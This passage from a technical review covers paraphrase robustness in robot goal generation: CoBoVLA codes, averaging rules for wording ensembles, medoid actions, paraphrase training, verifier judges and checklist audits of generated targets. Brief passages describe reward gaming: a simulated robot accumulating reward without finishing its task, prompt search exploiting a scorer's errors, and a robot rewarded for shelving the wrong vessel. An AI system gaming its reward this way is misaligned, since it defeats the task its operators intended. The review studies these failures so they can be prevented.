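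### From wording to goal to action

The closest experiment to a complete chain uses a robot with a simple internal goal. Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026), in *CoBoVLA*, built a policy whose text encoder turns the instruction into a short code for each step of the task. A planner uses the code and the camera images to choose a sequence of movements, and another network carries them out. Neither the planner nor this network receives the instruction, so wording can affect the robot's behaviour only by changing the code, as with the picture in SuSIE.

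Because the codes are visible, Arora and colleagues could check whether each paraphrase selected the right goal before looking at what the robot did. The table covers all 4,092 paraphrases in LIBERO-Para.

| Code produced from the paraphrase | Share of attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The right task | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| The right task and an unnecessary second step | 0.9% | 100% |
| No known task | 10.2% | 32.9% |
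| A different task | 4.4% | 0% |

With the right code, the robot did about as well as it did with the standard instructions (91.4%). When the code differed in any way, including by an extra step, success averaged 27.2%. In 181 attempts, the paraphrase produced the code for a different task, and the robot carried out that task in 175 of them.

In one example, the original instruction was "put the bowl on top of the cabinet". When a paraphrase used "sideboard" instead of "cabinet", the encoder produced the code for "put the bowl on the plate" in 32 out of 34 cases. In the case the researchers illustrate, the robot put the bowl on the plate. It moved correctly, but the encoder had given it the wrong goal.

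Rounding to a limited set of codes helps when it gives slightly different sentences the same code. When Arora and colleagues gave the planner the continuous values from before rounding, success on a sample of 200 paraphrases fell from 77% to 65.5%, though they trained each version only once. But a slightly larger difference between sentences can produce the code for an entirely different task, as "sideboard" did.

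The researchers also found an accidental test of rewording. Some copies of LIBERO store differently worded instructions for five of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, such as "open the middle layer of the drawer". On those tasks, CoBoVLA succeeded in 46 of 50 attempts with the standard wording and 28 with the alternative. SmolVLA's successes fell from 37 to 11. Two laboratories with different copies could therefore get very different results on what they believe is the same benchmark.

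CoBoVLA is a much simpler case than generating a picture of the goal. Its encoder trained on about 27,000 paraphrases written by a language model, and the test covers only ten tasks. An image generator can draw almost anything, including goals that no robot could reach.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies rewords a description, checks how the generated picture or video changes, and then has a robot use it as a goal. Wang and colleagues came close by testing two policies that build on video prediction. On LIBERO-Goal, FastWAM's success fell from 96.5% with the standard instructions to 51.2% with paraphrases. Cosmos Policy's fell from 97.9% to 70.5%, a result they list as awaiting verification. They didn't score the predicted videos, so the wording may have changed the prediction, the choice of actions or both.

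For now, the effect on a robot can only be estimated by combining separate measurements. If a wording produces the right goal with probability q, and the robot succeeds with probability a when the goal is right and b when it is wrong, then

success = q·a + (1 − q)·b

In CoBoVLA, a is 0.91 and b is 0.27, so every 10-point fall in q lowers success by about 6.4 points. In the invented kitchen test, "put the mug on the shelf" gave a correct picture 90% of the time and "place the cup on the shelf" 50%. With CoBoVLA's values, the robot would succeed in about 85% of attempts with the first wording and 59% with the second. These figures are only illustrative, because a and b will differ for other robots and other kinds of goals.

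A direct test would generate goals from both sentences using the same camera image and seeds, score them against the commitment checklist, and run the robot several times towards each. If the policy takes the instruction as input along with the goal image, as GR-MG and π0.7 do, the tester should also pair the "cup" image with the "mug" sentence and vice versa, to see which input the robot follows when they conflict.

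Yin and Zhang ran a similar test on a version of π0.5 that received the instruction through both its own language model and T5. When they gave π0.5's own language model the instruction for a different task, success on LIBERO-Para fell from 75.6% to 2.9%. When they changed only T5's instruction, success was still 74.0%, so the robot was relying almost entirely on its original language model.

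## Averaging and choosing among paraphrases

When "mug" and "cup" produce different goals, a system can combine the outputs from several wordings of the same description instead of picking one blindly. Such a set of wordings is called a prompt ensemble. Combining the outputs helps if the wordings lead to different mistakes, which can cancel out, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the wordings share.

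| Rule | What the agent receives | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | The average probability of each outcome | Probabilities or counts of outcomes |
| Normalised geometric mean | The product of the n probabilities, to the power 1/n, rescaled to sum to 1 | Probabilities without accidental zeros |
| Vote | The most common outcome | Outcomes sorted into categories |
| Medoid | The output closest to all the others | A measure of distance and at least three outputs |
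| Confidence weighting | An average or choice that favours confident outputs | Confidence that tracks correctness |
| One best wording | The output of the highest-scoring wording | A reliable scorer |

### Prompt ensembles in CLIP

For models that link text and images, averaging paraphrases goes back to CLIP. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a mug", and picks the closest match. In the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), using 80 texts per category instead of one raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, by 3.5 percentage points. The 80 texts included "a bad photo of a mug" and "a sculpture of a mug".

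CLIP averages the text vectors, as *PerceptionCLIP* (2023) sets out, and compares the result with the image. Let u be the image vector, v₁ to vₙ the text vectors, all of length 1, and v̄ the average of the text vectors. The score is then

u · v̄ / ‖v̄‖ = (1/‖v̄‖) · (1/n) Σᵢ u · vᵢ

An image's score against the averaged text vector is the average of its scores against the separate paraphrases, multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on the image. For a CLIP reward with one goal sentence, like the one Rocamonde and colleagues used to make a robot kneel, averaging the text vectors therefore ranks situations exactly as averaging the rewards would.

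Other rules for combining templates also work for classification. In *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a majority vote over seven templates raised the accuracy of an adapted CLIP by roughly 1.5 to 2 points. A template such as "a photo of a rose, a type of flower" helps with only a few tasks, so *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023) weights the templates in a pool of 247, without using labelled images.

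These templates share the category name but differ in everything else, so they aren't paraphrases. A sculpture of a mug, for example, is not a mug. The templates suit a task where only the category matters, but a goal description must also specify where the mug ends up and what stays in place.

### Two averages and the order of the divergence

Let t₁ to tₙ be the target distributions from n wordings. Their arithmetic mean a and normalised geometric mean g are

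a(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ(x)

g(x) = (1/Z) [ t₁(x) · t₂(x) · … · tₙ(x) ]^(1/n)

where Z makes the probabilities in g sum to 1. Each mean is the single distribution closest to the whole set, but for opposite orders of the KL divergence.

The geometric mean minimises the average KL(q ‖ tᵢ), with the combined target q written first. Expanding the logarithm gives

(1/n) Σᵢ KL(q ‖ tᵢ) = Σₓ q(x) ln q(x) − Σₓ q(x) · (1/n) Σᵢ ln tᵢ(x)

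The average of the logarithms on the right is ln [Z g(x)], so

(1/n) Σᵢ KL(q ‖ tᵢ) = KL(q ‖ g) − ln Z

Z doesn't depend on q, and KL(q ‖ g) is smallest when q equals g.

The arithmetic mean minimises the average KL(tᵢ ‖ q). *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) outlines a short proof. The only part of this average that depends on q is −Σₓ a(x) ln q(x), the cross-entropy between a and q, which is smallest when q equals a. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) gives the full identity:

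(1/n) Σᵢ KL(tᵢ ‖ q) = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(tᵢ ‖ a) + KL(a ‖ q)

For two wordings, the term without q is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is about 0.07 for "mug" and "cup".

Papers on averaging also use opposite names for the same KL divergence. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls KL(q ‖ tᵢ) the reverse divergence, while *Waste Not, Want Not* (de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore, 2025) calls it forward.

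Razafindralambo and colleagues compare the arithmetic mean to a logical OR and the geometric mean to a logical AND. Suppose one wording gives a dangerous outcome a probability of one in a million and another gives it 0.01. The arithmetic mean is about 0.005 and the geometric mean about 0.0001, so the geometric mean keeps the probability low if even one wording nearly rules the outcome out. But if a small sample of "cup" pictures contained no shelved mug, the geometric mean would give the person's actual goal a probability of zero. Replacing zeros with a small positive number before averaging avoids this.

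Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that the arithmetic and geometric means both give any outcome a log-probability at least as high as the average of its log-probabilities under the separate distributions. Other averages, such as the harmonic mean, can fall below this bound. In the kitchen example, the combined target must therefore give the shelved mug a probability of at least 0.73. The arithmetic mean gives it 0.75 and the geometric mean 0.79, but the "mug" wording alone gives it 0.90. Averaging protects against an unlucky choice of wording, but it produces a worse target than the best wording would have.

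### The averaged kitchen target

| Target | Mug on shelf | Glass on shelf | Nothing moved | KL from mug policy | KL from nearest-vessel policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mug" | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| "Cup" | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The robot still grabs the nearest vessel under both averages, as it did under "cup" alone, because its choice switches only close to the "mug" target and both averages fall well short of that target.

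For the geometric mean, the identity above shows exactly what happens. Putting the policy's own distribution p in place of q gives

KL(p ‖ g) = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(p ‖ tᵢ) + ln Z

An agent that pursues the geometric mean therefore picks the policy with the lowest average divergence across the wordings. This is the nearest-vessel policy, which averages 0.35, compared with 0.53 for the mug policy. The mug policy's divergence is 0.28 lower than the nearest-vessel policy's under the "mug" target, but 0.64 higher under the "cup" target.

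With more wordings, the choice of average can determine which policy wins. Suppose four wordings produce the "mug" target and one produces the "cup" target. The arithmetic mean of the targets is (0.84, 0.14, 0.02), and the nearest-vessel policy wins narrowly, with 0.40 to the mug policy's 0.42. The geometric mean is about (0.87, 0.11, 0.02), and the mug policy wins, with 0.39 to the nearest-vessel policy's 0.49.

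The result therefore also depends on how many sentences of each kind someone happened to write. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that duplicating a member changes neither average if the copies share the original's weight. A tester can apply the same idea to near-copies, for example by splitting one weight among all the sentences that use "cup".

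A vote would solve the kitchen robot's problem, because the shelved mug is the most probable outcome under both wordings. The vote makes the shelved mug the whole target, and the mug policy wins easily. However, a vote also discards the probabilities, so if most wordings had wrongly favoured the glass, the glass would have become the whole target.

### Both averages in a language model

De Mijolla and colleagues tried both the arithmetic and the geometric mean on text. GPT-4o mini rephrased each prompt, and the model under test computed its next-token probabilities for every phrasing. The system then drew one token from the combined distribution and repeated the process. The researchers chose the geometric mean because the arithmetic mean tended to give worse answers and sometimes led to tokens that were likely under only some of the phrasings. They give no figures for this comparison.

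They also tested a way to remove chance differences between answers. A language model can draw a token by adding a separate random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to each token's log-probability and choosing the token with the largest total. Reusing the same random numbers for two wordings makes the answers more alike without changing the probabilities for either wording, much as reusing a seed does for images. Their method also reuses the numbers from one position in the text to the next.

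To measure the effect, they rephrased 300 questions and had another model score the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Neither | Geometric mean | Recycled noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 86.3 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 85.6 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.0 | 72.3 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3 base | 71.2 | 71.5 | 80.1 | 82.0 |

On its own, averaging over wordings added at most 1.3 points, while recycled noise added up to 9. For these small models from 2023 and 2024, chance seems to have caused more of the inconsistency than wording did. The scores measure similarity, so they don't show whether the answers became more accurate.

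By their formula, independent draws from the kitchen's "mug" and "cup" targets agree 57% of the time, and draws with shared noise agree almost 70%. That is nearly the maximum for targets that differ by 30 percentage points. But even with shared noise, the "cup" wording puts the glass on the shelf in 38% of draws.

### Averaging pictures and actions

Averaging the probabilities of outcomes never creates a new outcome, because drawing a goal from the arithmetic mean is the same as choosing a wording at random and using its picture. Averaging the pictures themselves can create a new outcome. The pixel average of a shelved mug and a shelved glass shows a faint version of each, which neither wording describes. If one picture has the mug at the left end of the shelf and the other has it at the right end, averaging the positions puts it in the middle, where something else may be standing.

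Actions have the same problem. In their study of paraphrased robot instructions, Li and colleagues give the example of two grasps that approach an object from opposite sides. Either grasp would work, but averaging them would cause a collision.

They therefore used the medoid, the action with the smallest total distance to the others. It is always an action the policy proposed, and one strange proposal can't move it far from the rest. A medoid of goal images would need a distance such as the number of checklist items on which two images differ, rather than a measure of overall resemblance.

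### Why consensus failed on a robot

Li and colleagues tested whether paraphrases could correct one another, using vision-language-action models, which have no generated goal. They start by writing the action that the policy chooses for wording k as

A_k = a* + b_k + ε_k

where a* is a correct action, b_k is the systematic error (bias) that wording k causes, and ε_k is random error that averages zero. If the random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of K actions is

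‖ (1/K) Σₖ b_k ‖² + (1/K²) Σₖ E‖ε_k‖²

The random part shrinks as K grows. The systematic part shrinks only if the biases point in different directions.

Suppose three wordings make a robot put the mug an average of 2, 3 and 4 centimetres too far right, and each placement also has random error with a variance of 4. Choosing one wording at random gives an expected squared error of about 13.7, and averaging the three placements reduces it only to 10.3. If the biases were instead 3 centimetres left, 1 right and 2 right, averaging would reduce the expected squared error from 8.7 to 1.3.

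They then ran the original OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of ten simulated tasks, with 250 attempts under each condition. The policy had been trained on one sentence per task.

| How the robot chose its actions | Success |
|---|---|
| Training instruction | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase for the whole attempt | 47.6% |
| Medoid of three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| Most confident of three paraphrases | 57.6% |
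| Medoid of four random samples from one paraphrase | 58.0% |
| Medoid of the training instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8% |
| Medoid of four random samples from the training instruction | 86.4% |

The medoid of three paraphrases did 5.6 points better than a single paraphrase, a difference that chance could explain, but 32.4 points worse than the training instruction. Taking the medoid of four samples from one paraphrase worked at least as well as using three different paraphrases. That fits the formula, since repeated sampling reduces random error but not the paraphrase's bias.

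Adding the training instruction to the group raised success to 68.8%, but using that instruction alone would have been much better. The medoid was the training instruction's action at 28% of steps, barely more than the 25% expected by chance. Picking one of the four instructions at random at each step gave almost the same success rate, 66.4%.

Confidence, measured as the average log-probability that the policy gave to its own action, was also a poor guide. When the four candidates included the one instruction used in training, that instruction produced the most confident action at only 37% of steps, so confidence barely distinguished it from the other three.

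Stronger policies had less lost performance to recover and benefited little. On LIBERO-Spatial with an extra mug added as a distraction, the medoid changed OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 1.4 points, which is within the range of chance. On LIBERO-Goal, where one paraphrase lowers that policy's success rate by 10.4 points, the medoid of paraphrases recovered 3.6 of those points, which is also not a reliable gain. Querying four wordings also took about three times as long as querying one.

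### When errors cancel

Averaging paraphrases should work when no wording is much better than the rest and different wordings lead to different errors. CLIP learned from captions of every kind, so it doesn't favor a single wording, whereas OpenVLA had one good sentence per task and many worse ones. Image and video generators also learn from varied captions, so averaging may work for them, but the robot results can't show whether the generators' errors cancel across paraphrases.

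The choice of paraphrases matters more than their number. The image generators tend to put the first object mentioned on the left, so ten sentences that all mention the mug before the glass will produce the same bias, however much their verbs differ. Adding sentences that mention the glass first would balance this bias. Similarly, if a generator draws a drinking glass for "cup", "place the cup on the shelf" and "set the cup on the shelf" will probably both fail.

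Using the same seed for every wording makes a test of wording fairer, but in an ensemble it is likely to make the random errors similar, so averaging removes less of them. An ensemble should use several seeds for each wording.

### Training on paraphrases

Li and colleagues had more success with retraining, which VARI also uses on video generators. They kept OpenVLA's demonstrations and correct actions but replaced each instruction with one of 210 paraphrases for the ten tasks. A control version received the same amount of extra training with the original instructions. The training took about an hour.

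| Version of OpenVLA | Training instruction | Paraphrase | New style of paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

After paraphrase training, success was 2.0 points higher with a paraphrase than with the training instruction, a difference not distinguishable from zero. The control still lost 32.0 points, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a second training run, the changes were −2.0 points with paraphrase training and −36.8 points for the control. The benefit also carried over to phrasings held back from training, which used polite openings and filler words.

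The policy still used the instruction, since its success stayed near zero (2.8%) when it was given the instruction for another task. On LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, paraphrase training cut the drop in success from 36.8 points to 4.0, while the control dropped 43.6 points.

The remaining weak point was instructions with typing errors or odd capitals, which the training set left out. These lowered performance by about 7 points, although the drop was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Language models wrote all of the paraphrases, including the held-out ones, so people's phrasing could be harder.

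*CoTinyVLA* (2026) reports a similar result for a small robot policy. Its training set had only 40 instructions, and the developers expanded each into 20 paraphrases. Without the paraphrases, success on LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions fell by 12.3 points, while results for the six other kinds of change, such as camera angle, stayed the same.

After OpenVLA had trained on paraphrases, using the medoid made no measurable difference. Replacing the user's sentence with the closest training instruction picked the wrong instruction for a quarter of the LIBERO-Spatial paraphrases with a new sentence structure. This method also requires a fixed list of tasks.

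### Choosing with a separate judge

Averaging outputs requires their errors to cancel, while choosing one requires only a good candidate and a judge that can recognise it. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a judge for robots, CoVer, in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*. They trained it to give similar vectors to instructions and actions that match, and different vectors to those that don't. The training data included 16 synthetic rewordings of each instruction.

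Before the robot starts, a vision-language model looks at the scene and writes rewordings of the user's instruction. At each decision, the policy proposes five actions for each of eight wordings. CoVer scores all 40 actions against the original instruction, picks the wording with the highest average score, and then picks the highest-scoring action for that wording. A bad rewording therefore can't change the standard CoVer uses to judge actions.

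They tested this with deliberately difficult instructions in the SIMPLER simulator, starting from the policy π0.

| Method | Familiar scenes | Scenes with unfamiliar clutter |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 with one random rewording | 42.3% | 28.7% |
| π0 trained on paraphrases, with CoVer | 65.5% | 62.0% |

A random rewording barely changed the averages, but results were very uneven across tasks, with 78% success at putting an eggplant in a basket and 1% at putting a drinks can on a plate. Some wordings were much better than others, and CoVer could often exploit the difference.

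In this study, training on paraphrases without a judge raised success in familiar scenes only from 41.5% to 44%, far less than in the OpenVLA study. The instructions were probably harder, since Kwok and colleagues chose them to make robots fail, whereas OpenVLA was given ordinary rewordings of ten known tasks. Paraphrase training may therefore fix failures on reworded familiar requests but help little with difficult ones.

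CoVer's choices depend on how accurately it interprets the original instruction. If it also interpreted "cup" as the glass, it would reliably pick the wrong action.

### Searching for a better prompt

A program can also search for one good wording in advance. *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues, 2024) describes OPT2I, an early example for image generators. A language model writes five rewordings of the user's prompt, and the generator produces four images from each. An automatic scorer then compares the images with the original prompt. The language model receives the best wordings so far, with their scores, and writes five more. This repeats for up to 30 rounds.

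The search raised the score by up to 24.9 percentage points on a set of difficult prompts. But writing 150 paraphrases at once and keeping the best raised it by 22.2 points in the same setting, so most of the gain came from trying many wordings.

Part of such a gain can be luck. Suppose the generator draws the right picture 60% of the time regardless of wording. If 150 wordings were tested with four independent images each, about 19 would score four out of four by chance, and the search would pick a prompt that only looked perfect. Retesting that prompt with new seeds would reveal this.

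The search also exploits the scorer's mistakes. For "four teacups surrounding a kettle", every optimised prompt got a perfect score although the images still showed the wrong number of teacups. Mañas and colleagues warn that using such a scorer as the objective may make its failures worse, because the search favours any picture the scorer overrates. Some of the winning prompts also added content that would change a robot's goal, such as turning "a flower" into "a vibrant flower arrangement".

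*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) presents Demo2Reward, which uses human labels to rely less on an automatic scorer. A vision-language model classifies videos of the robot by whether the task is complete, and its output is the reward. Before the robot is trained, a second model rewrites the task instruction to correct the first model's mistakes on a few demonstrations. Three demonstrations were enough in simulation. Each one supplies many labeled clips, because any clip that stops before the task is complete should get a reward of zero.

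The search keeps a new instruction if it raises

(share of unfinished clips correctly rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips correctly accepted)

The weight is small because false rewards are dangerous. With the original wording, one simulated robot collected more and more reward without completing its task. For a task of moving a can, the search reduced the share of unfinished clips that earned a reward from 26.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of finished clips that earned one from 100% to 68.8%. The formula's score rose from 0.749 to 1.007.

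An instruction that made the model reject everything would score almost as high, at 1.000, but the robot would learn nothing from it. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search rarely recovers once it reaches such an instruction, so they ran ten searches and kept the best result.

The better instructions helped the robots learn. In simulation, they raised success rates by up to 40 percentage points over the original wording. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, they worked about as well as a hand-written reward and about 20 points better than the original wording.

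The search can still produce a false instruction. One optimised instruction described a blue stick as red, apparently because of how the gripper looked beside it, and this wording made the model judge the clips more accurately. A person checking the instruction would think it described the wrong object, and it might stop working under another camera angle. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the method could overfit to its few demonstrations if visual conditions change.

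Successful demonstrations also leave out many ways to fail. In the kitchen, they would show the mug on its way to the shelf but never the glass. An instruction that accepted any vessel could get a perfect score, and the robot could then earn its reward by putting the glass on the shelf. Adding a few labelled clips of the glass on the shelf would let the search reject that wording.

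## Checking a generated target before the agent adopts it

Better wordings and averaging can raise the share of correct goals, but the robot still acts on one particular target, and that target may show the glass on the shelf. The remaining safeguard is to check the target before the robot uses it. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Turn the description into a commitment checklist and have the person confirm it.
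2. Generate candidates from several wordings, with several seeds for each.
3. Have a judge, either a person or a model, compare each candidate with the checklist without knowing which wording produced it.
4. Sort the failures by wording.
5. Accept a candidate, generate more, or ask the person a question.

No published study appears to test this whole sequence, but there is evidence about most of the steps.

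### Confirming the checklist

If a language model interprets "cup" as the glass rather than the mug, its checklist will require the glass on the shelf, and even a perfect judge will approve the wrong pictures. The person can catch this mistake by reading the short checklist before the system generates any pictures. Outlining the mug in a photograph of the counter is safer, because the choice of word no longer matters. Confirmation takes a few seconds, so skipping it makes sense only when a mistake is easy to undo.

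Some existing systems have components that could be used for this check. The image generator in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) displays its current assumptions about the picture as a graph, which the user can edit directly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a language model to turn an instruction into conditions on named objects that software can test. In its example, the instruction is "move all the dishes from the table to the sink" and there are two dishes. The planner can score a plan that moves only one dish as likely and feasible, even though the plan fails the instruction. A checklist with a separate line for each dish would expose the failure.

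Longer checklists reject more correct pictures. If a judge is right about each item 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a correct picture passes a three-item checklist 86% of the time and an eight-item checklist only 66% of the time. The items worth keeping are mainly those that check for the right object and its final place. Chatterjee and colleagues found that these tracked a robot's success far better than photorealism did.

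### A judge that can abstain

The content audit in VARI, the training method for video generators, is a good model for the judging step. In each call, Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 24 frames of a video and a single commitment, but no prompt. Gemini had to choose "satisfied", "violated" or "uncertain", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each.

The audit counted a video as valid if every required commitment had at least a 0.70 probability of being satisfied and the average was at least 0.80. It counted a video as a failure if any required commitment had at least a 0.75 probability of being violated. Otherwise it abstained. The researchers set these thresholds using 600 human-labelled videos, aiming for at least 90% of the accepted labels to be correct.

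Suppose a kitchen picture scores 0.95 for the mug being on the shelf, 0.90 for nothing new appearing and 0.72 for the glass still being on the counter. It passes with an average of 0.86. If the mug partly hides the glass, the scores for the glass condition might instead be 0.50 for satisfied, 0.20 for violated and 0.30 for uncertain. The audit would then abstain, and a person could look at the picture or the system could generate another.

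Zhu and colleagues compared several ways to find faulty videos. Human reviewers, who did not know how each video had been chosen, checked 100 from each group.

| Reason for selecting the video as a failure | Real defects in 100 videos |
|---|---|
| Its score varied between equivalent wordings | 58 |
| Its score was low overall | 76 |
| The content audit found a violation | 85 |
| The audit found a violation and the score varied | 91 |

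The variation here is in the scoring, because the automatic scorer compared the same video with each equivalent prompt. A video can't satisfy one prompt and violate another with the same meaning, so some of the disagreement must come from the scorer, which made disagreement alone a poor sign of a defect. The audit made the large difference, while the gap between 85 and 91 could be due to chance.

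These figures don't show how many defects the audit missed. Reviewers agreed with the result for 96 of 100 videos that had passed both the audit and a screen on their scores, which is more useful for deciding whether to accept a goal. The audit's scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with human judgments, so they were still only a moderate guide to correctness.

A judge can also describe a candidate before learning what the candidate should show. In *EVO-WAM* (2026), a method for improving robot policies with generated video, one call describes the objects, their positions and any contact with the gripper without seeing the instruction. A second call receives the description, the images and the instruction, and the candidate must pass four separate checks. Each extra vote starts from a new description, and the system leaves unresolved candidates out of training. In a test of wording, the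 second call should receive the confirmed checklist instead of the instruction, because a judge that reads "cup" may approve the glass.

### Reading the pattern of failures

Candidates can all make the same mistake, such as showing the glass on the shelf, or they can all be correct but show the mug at different ends of the shelf. Checking each candidate against the checklist distinguishes these cases, and grouping the results by wording can help decide what to do next.

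| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every candidate passes | The generator handles the request | Accept one that passed |
| One wording fails under most seeds | The generator misreads that wording | Drop it and use the others |
| A few candidates fail under every wording | Chance | Accept one that passed |
| Nearly every candidate fails the same line | The generator can't draw it, or the line is wrong | Recheck the line, then try another generator |
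| Candidates pass but differ in something the checklist omits | The description leaves it open | Ask if the person might care |
| The judge is often uncertain | A hidden object or a vague line | Reword the line or have a person look |

In the invented kitchen test, pictures generated from sentences with "cup" failed half the time, while those from sentences with "mug" mostly passed. Since the person has confirmed that the mug should move, the system can use a picture generated from a "mug" sentence even if the person typed "cup".

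### Picking a candidate and rejecting them all

In *GHIL-Glue*, Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024) built an early filter for the goals that SuSIE and UniPi generate. They trained a classifier to estimate whether moving from the current camera image to a proposed subgoal would make progress on the instruction. The correct examples came from successful robot recordings. The incorrect ones paired a recording with the wrong instruction, paired it with a goal image from elsewhere, or swapped the start and the goal so that the task ran backwards. During use, the generator proposed four to eight subgoals, and the robot pursued the one the classifier scored highest.

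They also trained the robot's policy to tolerate flaws in generated pictures by applying different crops and colour changes to the current image and the goal. The table shows the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, in the CALVIN simulator.

| | SuSIE | UniPi |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 2.94 | 1.02 |
| Classifier only | 2.96 | 1.36 |
| Training on flawed pictures only | 3.51 | 1.10 |
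| Both | 3.69 | 1.56 |

The classifier helped UniPi but barely helped SuSIE until the policy was made robust to visual flaws in the goal images. A goal image can therefore pass a content check and still be unusable for a particular policy. With both the classifier and the more robust policy, SuSIE's successes on a real robot rose from 65 to 84 out of 120.

GHIL-Glue always selects one of the candidate targets, even when all of them are wrong. Its incorrect training examples are random mismatches, many of which are probably easier to detect than a target with a glass in place of a mug.

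A later system, RIGVid, can reject a generated video. Patel, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations*, had GPT-4o look at four frames of each video and decide whether a hand had carried out the command. If GPT-4o decided it had not, the system generated another video, up to five in total. The table shows results for the video model Kling 1.6. Each success rate is based on ten videos per task.

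| Task | Videos that passed | Robot success, unfiltered | Robot success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring water | 83% | 80% | 100% |
| Lifting a lid | 66% | 60% | 80% |
| Placing a spatula | 55% | 50% | 90% |
| Sweeping rubbish | 45% | 20% | 70% |

Most of the filter's errors were rejections of usable videos, which waste time but do no harm. RIGVid's weak point is that it uses the fifth video even if all five fail the filter. If attempts are independent, this happens about 5% of the time for sweeping with Kling 1.6. With the older Kling 1.5, only 2% of sweeping videos passed, so the robot would receive a rejected video about 90% of the time. A safer system would stop and report the failure.

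Regeneration can also use feedback. *TADreamer* (2026), which plans routes for a robot that drives and flies, generates five videos per round with different seeds. A vision-language model selects one or writes corrections for the next round, though its selection didn't always match the one experienced operators chose. Corrections change the prompt, so new candidates should be checked against the original checklist.

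A developer can test whether a check is useful by comparing the outcomes of approved and unapproved plans. *Verify2Act* (2026) describes a system that predicts the outcome of a robot's plan and has a critic judge it. The system succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts, while a vision-language model that planned without the check succeeded in 32. When the researchers substituted a weaker prediction model on a real robot, 38% of plans ran without approval. Those plans succeeded 67% of the time and the approved ones 59%, so approval was almost useless for predicting success.

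Checking after the robot has acted doesn't replace checking the target beforehand. *NovaPlan* (2026) compares photographs from before and after each action with the last frame of the video plan. This can reveal that the robot dropped the mug. But if the plan wrongly shows the glass on the shelf, a robot that shelves the glass will match it. NovaPlan's critic also receives the goal in words, which may expose the error.

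### How far to trust the judge

The value of a check depends on how often the judge accepts wrong pictures and on how many wrong pictures it receives. Suppose a share r of the candidates are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted candidates that are right is

0.95r / [ 0.95r + 0.10(1 − r) ]

The share of accepted candidates that are right is 99% when the generator's success rate, r, is 0.9, as for "put the mug on the shelf" in the invented test, and 90% when r is 0.5, as for "place the cup on the shelf". If the generator is right only 2% of the time, the share falls to 16%. Repeated regeneration is therefore a poor remedy for a generator that almost never succeeds, because most of the accepted candidates will be wrong ones that the judge accepted by mistake.

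An acceptance rate of 10% for wrong pictures may be optimistic. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models as evaluators by planting errors in the outputs the models judged, which included generated images. The models often missed the errors, in some cases more than half the time, and struggled most with fine details of composition and position. If a judge accepts half of the wrong pictures, only 66% of the accepted "cup" pictures will be right. A tester can measure how often a judge accepts wrong pictures by including a few known to be wrong, such as photographs of the glass on the shelf.

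The judge is also sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each prompt asking a language model to grade text, such as an answer or a summary. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa. When a model graded five times with the same prompt, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it fell to 0.24 by one average and 0.40 by another. Ten people who graded with the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80.

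Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and they graded text, so current models that judge images may be steadier. Annotators rated the equivalence of the five wordings at 76 out of 100, so the wordings were not perfect paraphrases, but the people handled the differences much better than the models did.

No wording was best everywhere, and wordings that were closer in meaning did not give more consistent grades. After correcting for chance, agreement was slightly lower for yes/no questions (0.21) than for scales (0.28), even though the standard prompt matched the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases for yes/no questions and 44.0% for scales. A checklist of yes/no questions still needs testing on known failures to show that the judge can answer no.

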